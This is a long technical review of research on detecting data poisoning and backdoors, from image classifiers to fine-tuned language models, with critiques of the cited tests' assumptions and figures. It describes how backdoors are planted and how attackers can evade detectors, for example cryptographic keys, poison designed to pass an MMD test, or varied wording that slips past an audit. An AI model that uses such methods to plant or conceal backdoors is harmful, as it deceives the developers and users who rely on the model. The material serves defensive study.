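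When half of a set of 150 records was poisoned, the attack shifted the boundary that a classifier learns, but the defender's test gave a p-value of 0.24, which is no evidence of poisoning. In a direction perpendicular to the chosen one, the poisoned records lie about seven standard deviations from the clean ones, so a defender who had looked in that direction would have found nearly all of them.

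Keeping the direction secret might help in practice. Pichler and colleagues don't count this secrecy as a guarantee, because the attacker may find out how the test works. They argue that the attacker should be allowed to adapt to the defence.

The clean distribution in the proof is also very unlike real data. If every combination of pixels and label is equally likely, nearly all the pictures are random noise with random labels. A model could learn nothing from such data, and the poison in the proof, which is more noise, would not plant a backdoor. So the theorem shows that any guarantee of detection has to rest on some assumption about the clean data or the attack. It doesn't show that an attacker can hide a working backdoor among photographs of road signs from every possible test.

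Pichler and colleagues prove that a defender with the training set and enough clean data can detect poisoning almost as well as one who knows the attack, provided the allowed clean and poisoned distributions are sufficiently restricted. The restrictions must let a defender learn from clean data alone to recognise poisoned data almost as well as anyone could. Particular detectors can work for this reason, and they fail when an attack breaks the assumption they depend on.

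### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from examples in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A model trained on the altered dataset tended to classify other things as cats when they wore a hat. Every poisoned record was a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, so it isn't obvious why a detector should flag it.

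Some backdoors need no attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as a tennis ball, whatever else it shows. They also cite earlier work in which antlers had the same effect for the deer class of CIFAR-10. They argue that without knowledge of how natural images are distributed, nobody can tell a trigger from a feature that was there already, and that every defence must therefore assume something. They sort existing defences by what they assume:

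| Assumption | How it can fail |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoned and clean records have clearly different representations | An attacker who knows this can design poison whose representations blend in |
| The trigger is small or has some other known form | A hat is large and looks natural |
| Poisoned records don't help the model to classify clean ones | Some clean-label poison is compatible with the clean data |
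| Features too common for the attacker to fake are enough to classify well | Many useful features occur in only a few records |

One proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on records with that feature changes when one more such record is added to the training set. The rationale is that any natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger. The assumption helps a defender who already believes that a dataset is poisoned, but it can't be used to determine whether the dataset is poisoned, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature.

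Natural triggers also cause false alarms in methods that search a trained model for a pattern that reliably changes its output, so finding such a pattern doesn't prove that someone planted it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports these patterns in models trained on unpoisoned data, including a patch that works like a planted trigger in a model downloaded from a public source.

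The argument from hats is persuasive but not a proof, and it assumes the defender has no clean data for comparison. Someone with an earlier copy of ImageNet could see that cats in hats had become more common. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) gives a proof for a different kind of data. It considers controllers that engineers design directly from a machine's recorded inputs and sensor readings, without a model of how the machine works. An attacker can alter some of the stored readings.

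Suppose one machine has a temperature sensor and a pressure sensor, and a second machine is identical except that its first sensor shows the temperature plus half the pressure. If an attacker subtracts half the pressure from the first sensor's readings in the second machine's log, the altered log is identical to the one the first machine would have produced with no attack. The same file could therefore be clean data from the first machine or poisoned data from the second. Any detector given only the file must return the same result in both cases, and so must any method for identifying the altered sensor.

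More data doesn't help, because the two logs stay identical however long they run. Knowing that the attacker altered only one sensor doesn't help either. An engineer who knew how each sensor responds to the machine's state could check the readings against one another, but the method is meant to work without that knowledge. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that detection needs a further assumption, for instance that a long enough stretch of the log is free from attack, which would serve as a clean reference.

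### Innocent drift

A clean reference solves this problem only if clean data never changes. Under the first premise of Pichler and colleagues, all clean records come from exactly P0, so a defender who finds that a dataset doesn't fit P0 has found poison. But real clean data changes when a vendor replaces its cameras, a website changes its image compression, or the new photographs were taken in winter and the reference photographs in summer.

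The mixture model doesn't represent an attacker's intentions, so a test that rejects P0 can be correct even when nobody has attacked. If 5% of a new batch comes from a camera that wasn't in use when the defender collected the reference, the batch follows (1 − 0.05)P0 + 0.05Q, where Q is the distribution of pictures from the new camera. A dataset with a poison fraction of 5% has the same formula.

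Larger datasets make this worse. Suppose innocent drift raises the average score by 0.005 standard deviations, a fifth of the shift that poison caused in the earlier example with 2,500 weakly poisoned pictures. With 50,000 pictures, the average moves by about 1.1 standard errors, and a test designed for a 5% false positive rate raises a false alarm about 30% of the time. With five million pictures, the average moves by about 11 standard errors, and the test almost always raises one. The 5% rate was calculated correctly for data drawn from exactly P0, which the defender no longer has.

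A defender can reduce false alarms by measuring how much clean batches normally differ from one another and allowing for that variation when setting the alarm threshold. The alarm would then miss any poison that alters the data no more than a harmless change, such as a new camera. Practical tests for comparing two samples have the same difficulty, because they can show that the samples differ but the defender still has to find out why.

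### The claim that working attacks are always detectable

The impossibility proof didn't require the poison to affect the model, but a real attacker wants it to. Esfandiari and colleagues try to use this requirement to guarantee detection. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which attaches error rates to a model's predictions without assuming that the data follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

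Conformal prediction assumes the data is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the records is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though they aren't independent. If a new record is exchangeable with the ones the defender already has, it's equally likely to rank anywhere among them on any score.

A non-conformity score measures how badly a label fits an input, given a dataset. To test a label for a new picture, the defender adds the picture with that label to n existing records and scores all n + 1. The conformal p-value is the share of the n + 1 that score at least as high as the new record. If 4 of 99 existing records do, the p-value is (4 + 1)/100, or 0.05. By the ranking argument, the p-value for the correct label is at or below ε with probability at most ε.

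The defender keeps every label whose p-value is above ε. These labels form the prediction set, which contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε.

The Conformal Separability Test computes these p-values from two datasets, one known to be clean and one under suspicion. For each label, it takes the smaller of the two p-values, and then it takes the largest of these results over all labels. If the answer is at or below ε, the two prediction sets have no label in common, and the test flags the input. Here are some invented values for a stop sign with a yellow square:

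| Label | p-value from clean set | p-value from suspect set | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The result is 0.02, which is below ε = 0.05, so the test flags the picture. Without the yellow square, "stop" would have a high p-value under both datasets, and the test would not flag the picture.

Esfandiari and colleagues argue that such disagreement is rare when the data is not poisoned. If the two datasets are independent and each is exchangeable, both prediction sets contain the correct label with probability at least (1 − ε)². The probability that the sets have no label in common is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 9.75% at ε = 0.05. Their main theorem is that for an effectively poisoned dataset, the probability that both sets contain the correct label is below (1 − ε)².

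### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends mostly on how it defines "effectively". An attack is effective at a level r if two conditions hold for an input with the trigger. Under the clean data, the p-value of the attacker's label must be below both r and the p-value of the correct label. Under the poisoned data, the attacker's label must have the only p-value above r. The clean prediction set then lacks the attacker's label and the poisoned one contains only that label, so the two sets can't overlap and the test flags the input.

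An attack therefore counts as effective only if the test would detect it. This is close to circular, because attackers care about what the model does. Suppose the poisoned data gave "speed limit" a p-value of 0.40 and "stop" 0.20, with the clean values as before. A model that picks the label with the highest p-value would misread the sign, as the attacker wants. But "stop" is in both prediction sets at ε = 0.05, so the test misses the attack, which by definition isn't effective at that level. The attack becomes effective if r rises to 0.25, but then, under the theory, up to 44% of clean inputs could set off the test.

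The assumption that the clean and suspect datasets are independent is another difficulty. The suspect set is an altered copy of the clean one, so the two are dependent whatever the attacker does, and an unaltered copy would be even more dependent. Evidence of dependence is therefore not evidence of poisoning. The proof also puts the same random test record at the end of both sequences and assumes that the sequences are independent, which is impossible unless that record is fixed in advance.

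This mistake barely changes the limit on false alarms. Each prediction set misses the correct label with a probability of at most ε, so the probability that at least one of the two misses it is at most 2ε, even if they are dependent. At ε = 0.05, the limit is 10% instead of 9.75%. The guarantee of detection is much weaker. A test that missed 90% of triggered inputs at ε = 0.05 would still satisfy the theorem, which allows a miss rate of up to (1 − 0.05)², or 90.25%. Esfandiari and colleagues describe the guarantee as better than pure guessing.

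### What the experiments measured

The experiments gave far better results than the theorem requires. Esfandiari and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, with and without a patch as the trigger. They then applied the test to 500 pictures with the patch and 500 without it, none of which the models had seen in training. These are their results at ε = 0.05, with all figures in per cent:

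| Dataset | Stated poison rate | Attack success | Triggered inputs missed | Clean inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 10.0 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 97.6 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GTSRB | 0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB | 0.002 | 1.5 | 99.7 | 0.16 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 87.8 | 27.5 | 0.16 |
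| GTSRB | 0.1 | 99.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB | 1 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The error rates apply to single inputs at the moment of use. They don't measure how often the method would wrongly call a clean dataset poisoned, or how well it finds poisoned training records. To get these results, a defender would need pictures that already carry the attacker's trigger. With only ordinary test pictures, the method would flag almost nothing, even if the training data were poisoned.

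The defender would also need the training set as it was before the attack. Anyone with that copy could find every altered record by comparing its hashes with the suspect set's, without training a model. The test would be more useful with a separate clean sample as its reference, but the experiments didn't include this.

The poison rates must be percentages. If they were fractions, a rate of 1 would mean patching and relabelling every picture, yet the model trained at that rate still classified 93% of clean pictures correctly. As a percentage, a rate of 0.002 means one of the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, which seems very few for an attack that succeeds 69% of the time. The experimenters probably chose new pictures to poison in each of 200 passes through the data, so at this rate about 200 different pictures carried the patch at some point. If so, the rate is not a poison fraction in the usual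 sense, because there was no fixed poisoned dataset.

The traffic-sign results contain a smaller discrepancy. With 500 test pictures, every error rate should be a multiple of 0.2%, but 27.5% and 0.16% are not, so the test sets must have had some other size.

At a stated poisoning rate of 0.01% on the traffic signs, the attack succeeded 88% of the time and the test missed over a quarter of the triggered inputs, so an effective attack can still escape detection fairly often. With no poison at all, the test flagged 9.8% of the patched CIFAR-10 pictures. The two datasets were identical in that case, so their prediction sets could fail to overlap only if they were empty. The test flagged these pictures because the patch had made them look unlike any class.

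Esfandiari and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that makes the model misclassify one chosen picture. It succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. At ε = 0.15, the test missed 9% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 3%. Here too, the defender has to test the exact picture the attacker chose.

### How both results can be true

A simple test supports part of the positive claim when the defender knows the trigger and the class that the attacker is aiming for. The defender trains a model on the suspect set, adds the trigger to a random test picture, and raises an alarm if the model chooses the attacker's class. With the CIFAR-10 figures for a stated rate of 0.01%, the alarm would go off for about 10% of clean datasets and 97.6% of poisoned ones. The test's average error is about 6%, and using more test pictures would reduce it.

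For every attack that works reliably, there is a test that detects it, because the attack changes what the model does. This argument doesn't need conformal p-values. But Pichler and colleagues show that no single test is guaranteed to detect every attack.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger could try many candidate patterns, but the more they try, the more likely it is that one of them is an ordinary feature, such as a tennis ball, that affects the model's predictions the way a trigger would.

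### Stealth and robustness

Developers can also try to remove backdoors from a model without knowing whether it has any, usually by training it further on a little trusted data. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that a backdoor survives such repairs if the attacker poisons many records, but is then easier to detect. Poisoning fewer records makes the backdoor harder to detect, but a repair can then remove it with little loss of accuracy.

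One study covered six poisoning attacks on image classifiers and varied the number of poisoned records. Its defences dealt with every attack tested while reducing accuracy by at most 2%. The defences needed trusted data equal to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 (500 pictures) and 2.5% for ImageNet.

One detector distinguishes planted triggers from natural ones by repairing a copy of the suspect model and then looking for patterns to which the original is more sensitive than the copy. A natural weakness affects both models about equally, while a planted trigger mostly affects the original. The repaired copy stands in for a model trained on clean data, which the defender doesn't have. In larger models, this method and an older one often detected a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger accurately enough to repair the model.

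Lukas and Kerschbaum call the trade-off fundamental, but their evidence is experimental and covers particular attacks. Pichler and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out poison that their detector would miss. The trade-off still matters for judging attacks, because a paper that demonstrates an undetected backdoor and a durable one with different numbers of poisoned records hasn't demonstrated an attack that is both undetected and durable.

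The trade-off is weaker for an attacker who controls the model's parameters. Lukas and Kerschbaum used this control to build a backdoor that relies on only a small subset of the parameters, and found it harder to detect and harder to remove than backdoors planted through data.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that an attacker who controls training can use cryptography to build backdoors that no efficient test can find, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One construction adds a check to the model that activates the backdoor only if the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A defender who can query the model but can't see inside it would have to forge a signature to find an input that reveals the backdoor.

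Another construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who can read every weight and all the training data. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient procedure can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, yet the trainer can change the model's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. Anyone can discover and exploit triggers such as tennis balls and antlers, but using these backdoors requires the key.

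The training data is clean, so no test of it could reveal such a backdoor. The construction that hides the backdoor from a defender with full access has so far needed an unusual kind of network, whose units compute cosines. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists whether a more general method exists as a research problem in *Information Theory and Cryptography*.

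Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned data alone can't plant a backdoor of this kind when the attacker's secret reaches the model only through the labels. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and training on m examples labelled by this rule produces a model that follows it. Anyone else with m such examples can run the same training and get a model that follows the rule too. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, then training can't install it.

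Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The proof doesn't cover an attacker who uses the secret to design the poisoned inputs as well as their labels, as some clean-label attacks might. It is also about reconstructing a trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender in the proof has as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used. In practice, such examples come from trying to provoke bad behaviour or from investigating a past attack.

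## Tests that give one verdict for a whole dataset

Defenders seldom have examples of the trigger, but they can often compare a suspect dataset with something they trust. A global test can make this comparison by examining the data, one class of it, a learning algorithm's assumptions about it, or the trained model.

### Kernel two-sample tests

A two-sample test measures the evidence that a clean reference set and a suspect set come from different distributions. For photographs or text, most such tests use a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two records are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. *Training Set Camouflage* (2018) sets σ to the median distance between records.

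The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares similarity within the two sets to similarity between them:

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the suspect set − 2 × average k between the two sets.

If both sets have the same distribution, a suspect record is on average as similar to a reference record as to another suspect record, and the result is close to 0. *USAD* (2026) describes the MMD geometrically, as the distance between two points in an abstract space. The kernel maps each distribution to one of these points, called its mean embedding. With a Gaussian kernel, different distributions always have different points, so a large enough sample would in principle reveal any difference.

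Suppose MMD² comes out at 0.01. To find out whether that is large, the defender runs a permutation test:

1. Pool the two sets and shuffle the records.
2. Deal them into two groups of the original sizes and compute MMD² between the groups.
3. Repeat this 199 times.
4. Count the shuffles that gave 0.01 or more, add one, and divide by 200.

The result is the permutation p-value. If three shuffles reached 0.01, the p-value is (3 + 1)/200 = 0.02, which triggers an alarm set for p-values up to 0.05. When both sets have the same source, the real division into reference and suspect records is equivalent to one more random shuffle, so this alarm's false positive rate is at most 5% whatever the data look like.

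This guarantee holds only if the records are exchangeable. When a burst of near-identical photographs is originally all in one set, shuffling scatters it across both, so the test can flag clean data. Shuffling whole bursts instead of single photographs avoids the problem.

Like an average score, the MMD adds up many small differences. The point for the mixture (1 − γ)P0 + γPb lies a fraction γ of the way from the clean point to the poisoned one, so the MMD between clean and mixed data is γ × MMD(P0, Pb). Chance variation in the estimate of MMD² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so detection needs γ√n × MMD(P0, Pb) to be large. This is the earlier condition on kδ/√n, with the MMD in place of the shift δ. The test can therefore miss rare poison even if the poisoned records are blatant.

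The choice of kernel matters at least as much. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels is hardly affected by a small yellow square on a sign, because the square changes only a few pixels, while lighting and background can change almost every pixel between two photographs of the same sign. A kernel that ignores labels cannot detect label flipping. When Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars, the recordings themselves did not change, so the defender has to include the label in the kernel or test each class separately.

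Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied a related failure in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. Earlier researchers had found that the MMD test missed adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to fool a model that is already trained. The test detected these inputs after Gao and colleagues computed the kernel on features from a neural network, chose the kernel to maximise the test's power, and replaced shuffling with a resampling method that allows for dependence between records.

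Few published experiments apply the MMD to poisoned training sets, and its success at detecting adversarial inputs doesn't establish that it would work there. *Training Set Camouflage* studies a related problem from the attacker's side. A sender builds a training set that appears to be for an ordinary task but also teaches a secret one, and an inspector uses the MMD to compare that set with ordinary data. The sender chooses records that teach the secret task while keeping the inspector's statistic low. An attacker who knows which test a defender uses can therefore treat passing it as another constraint when choosing records.

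*Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests* (2020) proposes a countermeasure that screens the data before training, using a comparison that depends on a secret key. It is a practical counterpart to the secret projection direction that Pichler and colleagues considered, and it protects the defender only while the key stays secret.

### Classifier two-sample tests

The defender can also train a classifier on part of the data to distinguish suspect records from reference records, then measure its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers of each, accuracy should be close to 50% if the two sets have the same distribution. For N held-out records, chance variation has a standard deviation of 1/(2√N), so 51% accuracy on 10,000 records is two standard deviations above chance.

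The best accuracy any classifier can reach is

½ + (γ/2) × TV(P0, Pb),

where TV is the total variation distance. For the road signs, γ is 0.01. Even a classifier that recognises every patched picture has to guess on the others, so its accuracy can't exceed 50.5%. Distinguishing that from 50% with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate takes about 62,000 held-out records, which is more than the suspect set contains.

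Testing one class at a time requires far fewer records. Patched pictures make up 10% of the speed-limit class, so the best accuracy there is 55%, and about 620 held-out records are enough. If the defender tests all ten classes, with a false positive rate of 0.5% for each to keep the total at 5%, the number needed for each class rises to about 1,200.

Accuracy also discards useful evidence when poison is rare and blatant. A classifier that has learned to recognise the yellow square will give patched pictures the highest scores. If the 20 highest-scoring held-out pictures all come from the suspect set, the probability of this happening by chance is about one in a million, even if accuracy is barely above 50%.

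An alarm from either kind of two-sample test means only that the two sets differ, often because of innocent drift. The same problem arises with benchmark leakage, where a language model's training data includes test questions. To detect leakage, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, compare the model's behaviour on texts it was trained on with its behaviour on texts it wasn't. They first check whether a classifier can tell the two groups of texts apart without using the model.

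In the first experiments, a classifier could tell seen texts from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.95, because the two groups came from different collections. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen seen text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is chance. With a random split of a single collection, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54. Before relying on a clean reference, a defender can run the same check by testing whether a classifier can tell it apart from other data known to be clean.

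### Testing whether one class contains two groups

Testing by class suits backdoors because an attacker usually chooses one target class. In the road-sign example, the speed-limit class contains two groups, real speed-limit signs and patched stop signs. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called SCAn that measures the evidence for two such groups in the representations of each class.

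SCAn assumes that a representation is the sum of an identity, which all clean records in a class share, and a variation, which comes from things like lighting and pose. It also assumes that the variation has the same distribution in every class. The defender can then learn what normal variation looks like from clean data and use it to judge a class that may contain poison:

1. Compute representations for the training set and a small clean reference, using the model trained on the suspect data.
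2. Estimate the covariance matrix S of the variation from the reference.
3. Split each class into two groups by assigning records at random and then repeatedly moving each one to the group with the nearer centre, with distances measured relative to S.
4. Compute how much better two groups fit than one. This is J = Σ[(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μ_g)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_g)], where r is a record's representation, μ is the centre of its class and μ_g is the centre of its group.

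J is a log-likelihood ratio, and two groups fit better than one even in a clean class, so Tang and colleagues set the threshold by comparing classes with one another. They rescale the J values, divide each value's distance from the median by a robust estimate of the standard deviation across classes, and flag any class where the result exceeds e², or about 7.4.

SCAn is designed for backdoors whose trigger works only on pictures from one source class. The model must then use the trigger together with the rest of the picture, and the poisoned representations blend in with the clean ones. The comparison used 1,376 poisoned models trained on traffic signs and 320 trained on CIFAR-10 for each kind of backdoor. The table gives the percentage of clean classes that each method flagged when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of poisoned classes.

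| Method | Signs, ordinary trigger | Signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary trigger | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCAn | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4 | 95.3 | 5.4 | 92.5 |
| Activation Clustering | 0 | 77.5 | 0 | 21.1 |

Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign any picture to a given class. Activation Clustering splits each class in two, as SCAn does, but doesn't use clean data to estimate normal variation.

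SCAn performed very well in this comparison, but all the models were poisoned, so its false positives are clean classes inside poisoned datasets. The comparison doesn't measure how often SCAn would flag a clean dataset. If it flagged each of the 43 traffic-sign classes independently with a probability of 0.15%, about 6% of clean datasets would have at least one flagged class. A class that naturally contains two groups, such as cars seen from the front and from the side, could raise that figure.

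SCAn still worked on source-specific triggers when the reference set was only 0.3% of the dataset, and when up to 17% of the reference pictures in each class were poisoned. Attacks on many classes at once are harder to detect, because the threshold depends on most classes being clean. With a reference set of 1% of the data, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes once there were eight triggers. Targeting more than half the classes makes the median unreliable, but on ImageNet such an attack reduced the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%, which a developer would probably notice.

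Small attacks are a more practical weakness. Tang and colleagues poisoned about 2% of the training data in their main experiments. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, adapted SCAn to search training sets and tried it on smaller attacks:

| Dataset | Poisoned records | Share of dataset | Did SCAn flag the poisoned class? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
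| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | No |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | No |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 6,600 | 2.6% | Yes |

A rough calculation shows why 20 records are too few. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 pictures. Splitting a clean, normally distributed class in half raises J by about 0.64 per picture, or 3,200 in total. Separating k poisoned pictures whose centre lies d standard deviations from the clean centre raises J by about kd². For this separation to fit better than splitting the class in half, d has to be above 12 with 20 poisoned pictures, but only about 2.7 with 500.

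Lin and colleagues also found that SCAn began to work well on the two CIFAR-10 attacks when they gave it 104 and 300 poisoned pictures to analyse, without retraining the model. Tang and colleagues had estimated that SCAn needed about 50 to detect further triggered inputs reliably.

Contrary to the usual pattern, SCAn's alarm failed on ImageNet, but its split of the records identified the poisoned sources without error when Lin and colleagues grouped the pictures by the web address they came from. As with the 250 blatant records among ten million, the data contained evidence of poisoning that the global statistic did not detect.

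### Testing the assumptions behind a learning algorithm

A defender can also use a mathematical description of clean data instead of the data itself. Learning theory supplies such descriptions, because any proof that an algorithm learns well has to assume something about the data and its label errors. In *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that checks these assumptions on the training set before it returns a classifier.

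They study halfspaces, classifiers that divide the records with a flat boundary through the origin and label one side +1 and the other −1. The assumptions are that the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and that the labels have Massart noise, meaning each label is wrong with a probability that depends on the record but never exceeds a fixed rate below ½.

The algorithm either rejects the training set or accepts it and returns a classifier h. It has two guarantees, each of which holds with high probability:

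- **Completeness:** if the data fits the assumptions, the algorithm accepts.
- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, h has an error rate of at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error rate of any halfspace and ε is a tolerance the user chooses.

For soundness, the algorithm has to establish that no other halfspace would do much better than h, and there are too many to try. With normally distributed inputs, two halfspaces at an angle θ disagree on a share θ/π of the records. The algorithm cuts the space into thin strips parallel to the boundary of h and checks whether simple averages within each strip match those of a normal distribution. If they match closely enough, the θ/π rule holds approximately between h and every other halfspace. Another version of this check also works on subsets of the records, which is necessary because mislabelled records may be concentrated in one region.

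Soundness doesn't depend on the assumptions. When the algorithm accepts, h is close to the best halfspace for the dataset it received, even if an attacker wrote every record. Acceptance therefore rules out a needlessly bad fit to that dataset, but the dataset may still be poisoned.

This still limits the damage. Suppose a fraction γ of the accepted records is poison. Compare h with the halfspace that does best on the clean records. At worst, that halfspace gets all the poisoned records wrong and h gets them all right. Even then, the error rate of h on the clean records exceeds the best possible one by at most

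(γ + ε)/(1 − γ).

With γ and ε both at 0.01, the limit is about 2 percentage points. But a backdoor leaves accuracy on clean records almost unchanged, so a backdoored model could stay well within this limit. The limit also applies to average error, so with ε at 0.03, a classifier could get all of Dahme's trucks wrong and still satisfy soundness, since they were under 3% of the data.

A rejection is just as hard to interpret, because it means only that some assumption failed. Photographs violate the assumption of normally distributed inputs even without an attacker. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) covers boundaries that don't pass through the origin, but it also assumes a specific distribution of inputs.

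Goel and colleagues also prove that testing can be harder than learning. If labels are coin tosses, every classifier has an error rate of 50%, so learning is trivial, and a complete test must accept the data. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish such data from certain datasets that a halfspace can classify better than chance. An efficient complete test would therefore accept some of those datasets too. To be sound, it would have to return a good classifier for them, which no efficient algorithm can do, because that classifier would distinguish them from coin tosses.

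### What a trained model adds

A trained model can't contain more evidence of poisoning than its training data does. A defender with the data can train a model in the same way and apply any test of models to it, and the test will have the same error rates as it would on the original model.

That evidence can still be much easier to find in the model. Someone searching the data has to consider a vast number of possible triggers and messages. Training does part of this search, because it finds patterns that predict the answers and turns them into behaviour. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) trained a language model on about a thousand examples, of which at most 50 were poisoned poems that mentioned Guatemala. The model then mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the poems it wrote, so a few dozen of its poems are enough to reveal the pattern.

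The pattern appears only if the attack works. Esfandiari and colleagues found that a small increase in the poison rate can change attack success sharply, which they compare to a phase transition. Below the transition, the model shows little sign of the poison. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that equally successful attacks were much easier to detect in ImageNet models than in CIFAR-10 models. Clean-label attacks were slightly easier to detect than attacks that change labels, and they need more poisoned records to be equally successful.

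Sometimes the defender has the model but not its training data. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) gives the examples of someone who uses an app built on a classifier and of an old system whose training data is lost. The defender then uses whatever labelled examples they can collect of the same kind as the training data as the clean reference.

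A meta-classifier tests a suspect model by comparing it with other models. The defender trains many models, some on clean data and some on data poisoned in known ways. Each model becomes one example, described by its parameters or by its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and the meta-classifier learns to separate the two groups. The defender sets the alarm threshold using a further set of clean models. An alarm means that the suspect model resembles the poisoned ones in the collection, so the test may miss a new kind of attack or flag a clean model trained on unusual data. Sun and colleagues rejected the approach for their own problem because it requires a labelled population of clean and poisoned models.

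### An audit of 216 poisoned language models

Sun and colleagues examined fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing language model further on examples of particular tasks. In their attack, the poisoned examples all belong to one task, such as writing short poems, and their answers all contain text the attacker chose. There is no trigger, because the task itself brings out the behaviour. The auditor doesn't know the task or the text, but can query the fine-tuned model and the base model it started from.

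The base model serves as the clean reference. The audit has two stages:

1. **Find suspicious tasks.** Both models read the same prompts from 141 tasks, each followed by text that the base model wrote. At every position, the auditor compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token (a word or part of a word). The three tasks with the largest average difference go on to the next stage.
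2. **Look for repeated text.** The auditor collects answers from both models on those tasks and looks for strings of up to six words that never occur in the base model's answers. If the fine-tuned model uses the same string in at least 60% of its answers to a task, the audit raises an alarm and reports the task.

The second stage is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning also changes the probabilities. Sun and colleagues built 108 poisoned models from Llama-3.1-8B and 108 from Qwen2.5-7B, training each on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit flagged the model and identified the correct task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models, or 54% overall.

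Many of the missed attacks had hardly worked. Sun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the chosen text appears in at least 60% of answers. By that measure, 53 of the Llama attacks succeeded, and the audit reported the correct task for 45 of them (85%), compared with 11 of the other 55 (20%). The audit therefore mostly detects poison that has changed the model's behaviour, and a poisoned dataset can still pass.

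The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because the alarm uses the same 60% threshold as the definition of a successful attack. If the attacker's text is a fixed phrase containing a word that the base model and the prompts don't use, a successful attack on the right task sets off the alarm almost by definition. The audit deserves credit mainly for finding the task and keeping false alarms low.

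The audit flagged one of 30 clean models, a false positive rate of 3.3%. With so few models, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. The flagged model had learned to write "make sure" often in its dialogue summaries. In another set of 48 clean models, the audit flagged one or two, depending on which answers it sampled.

These figures depend on both the base model and the shortlist of tasks. Without the comparison with the base model's answers, the second stage detected 107 of the 108 Llama attacks when it was given the task, but it also flagged at least one task in 28 of the 30 clean models. When Sun and colleagues skipped the shortlist and searched all 141 tasks for repeated text, the audit flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, since each extra task is another chance for a false alarm.

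The auditor's list also has to include the attacker's task. After Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the audit classified 100 of 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. An attacker can also vary the wording. In one attack, the model alternated between five names for the same thing, and no single name reached 60%. A general attitude, such as the pro-British preference in the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, might not produce a repeated phrase.

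Sun and colleagues also tested whether access to the model's internal activations would help. They ranked the tasks by how much fine-tuning had changed the activations. The correct task was in the top three for 25 or 29 of the 108 Llama models, depending on which activations they used, compared with 73 when they used next-token probabilities.

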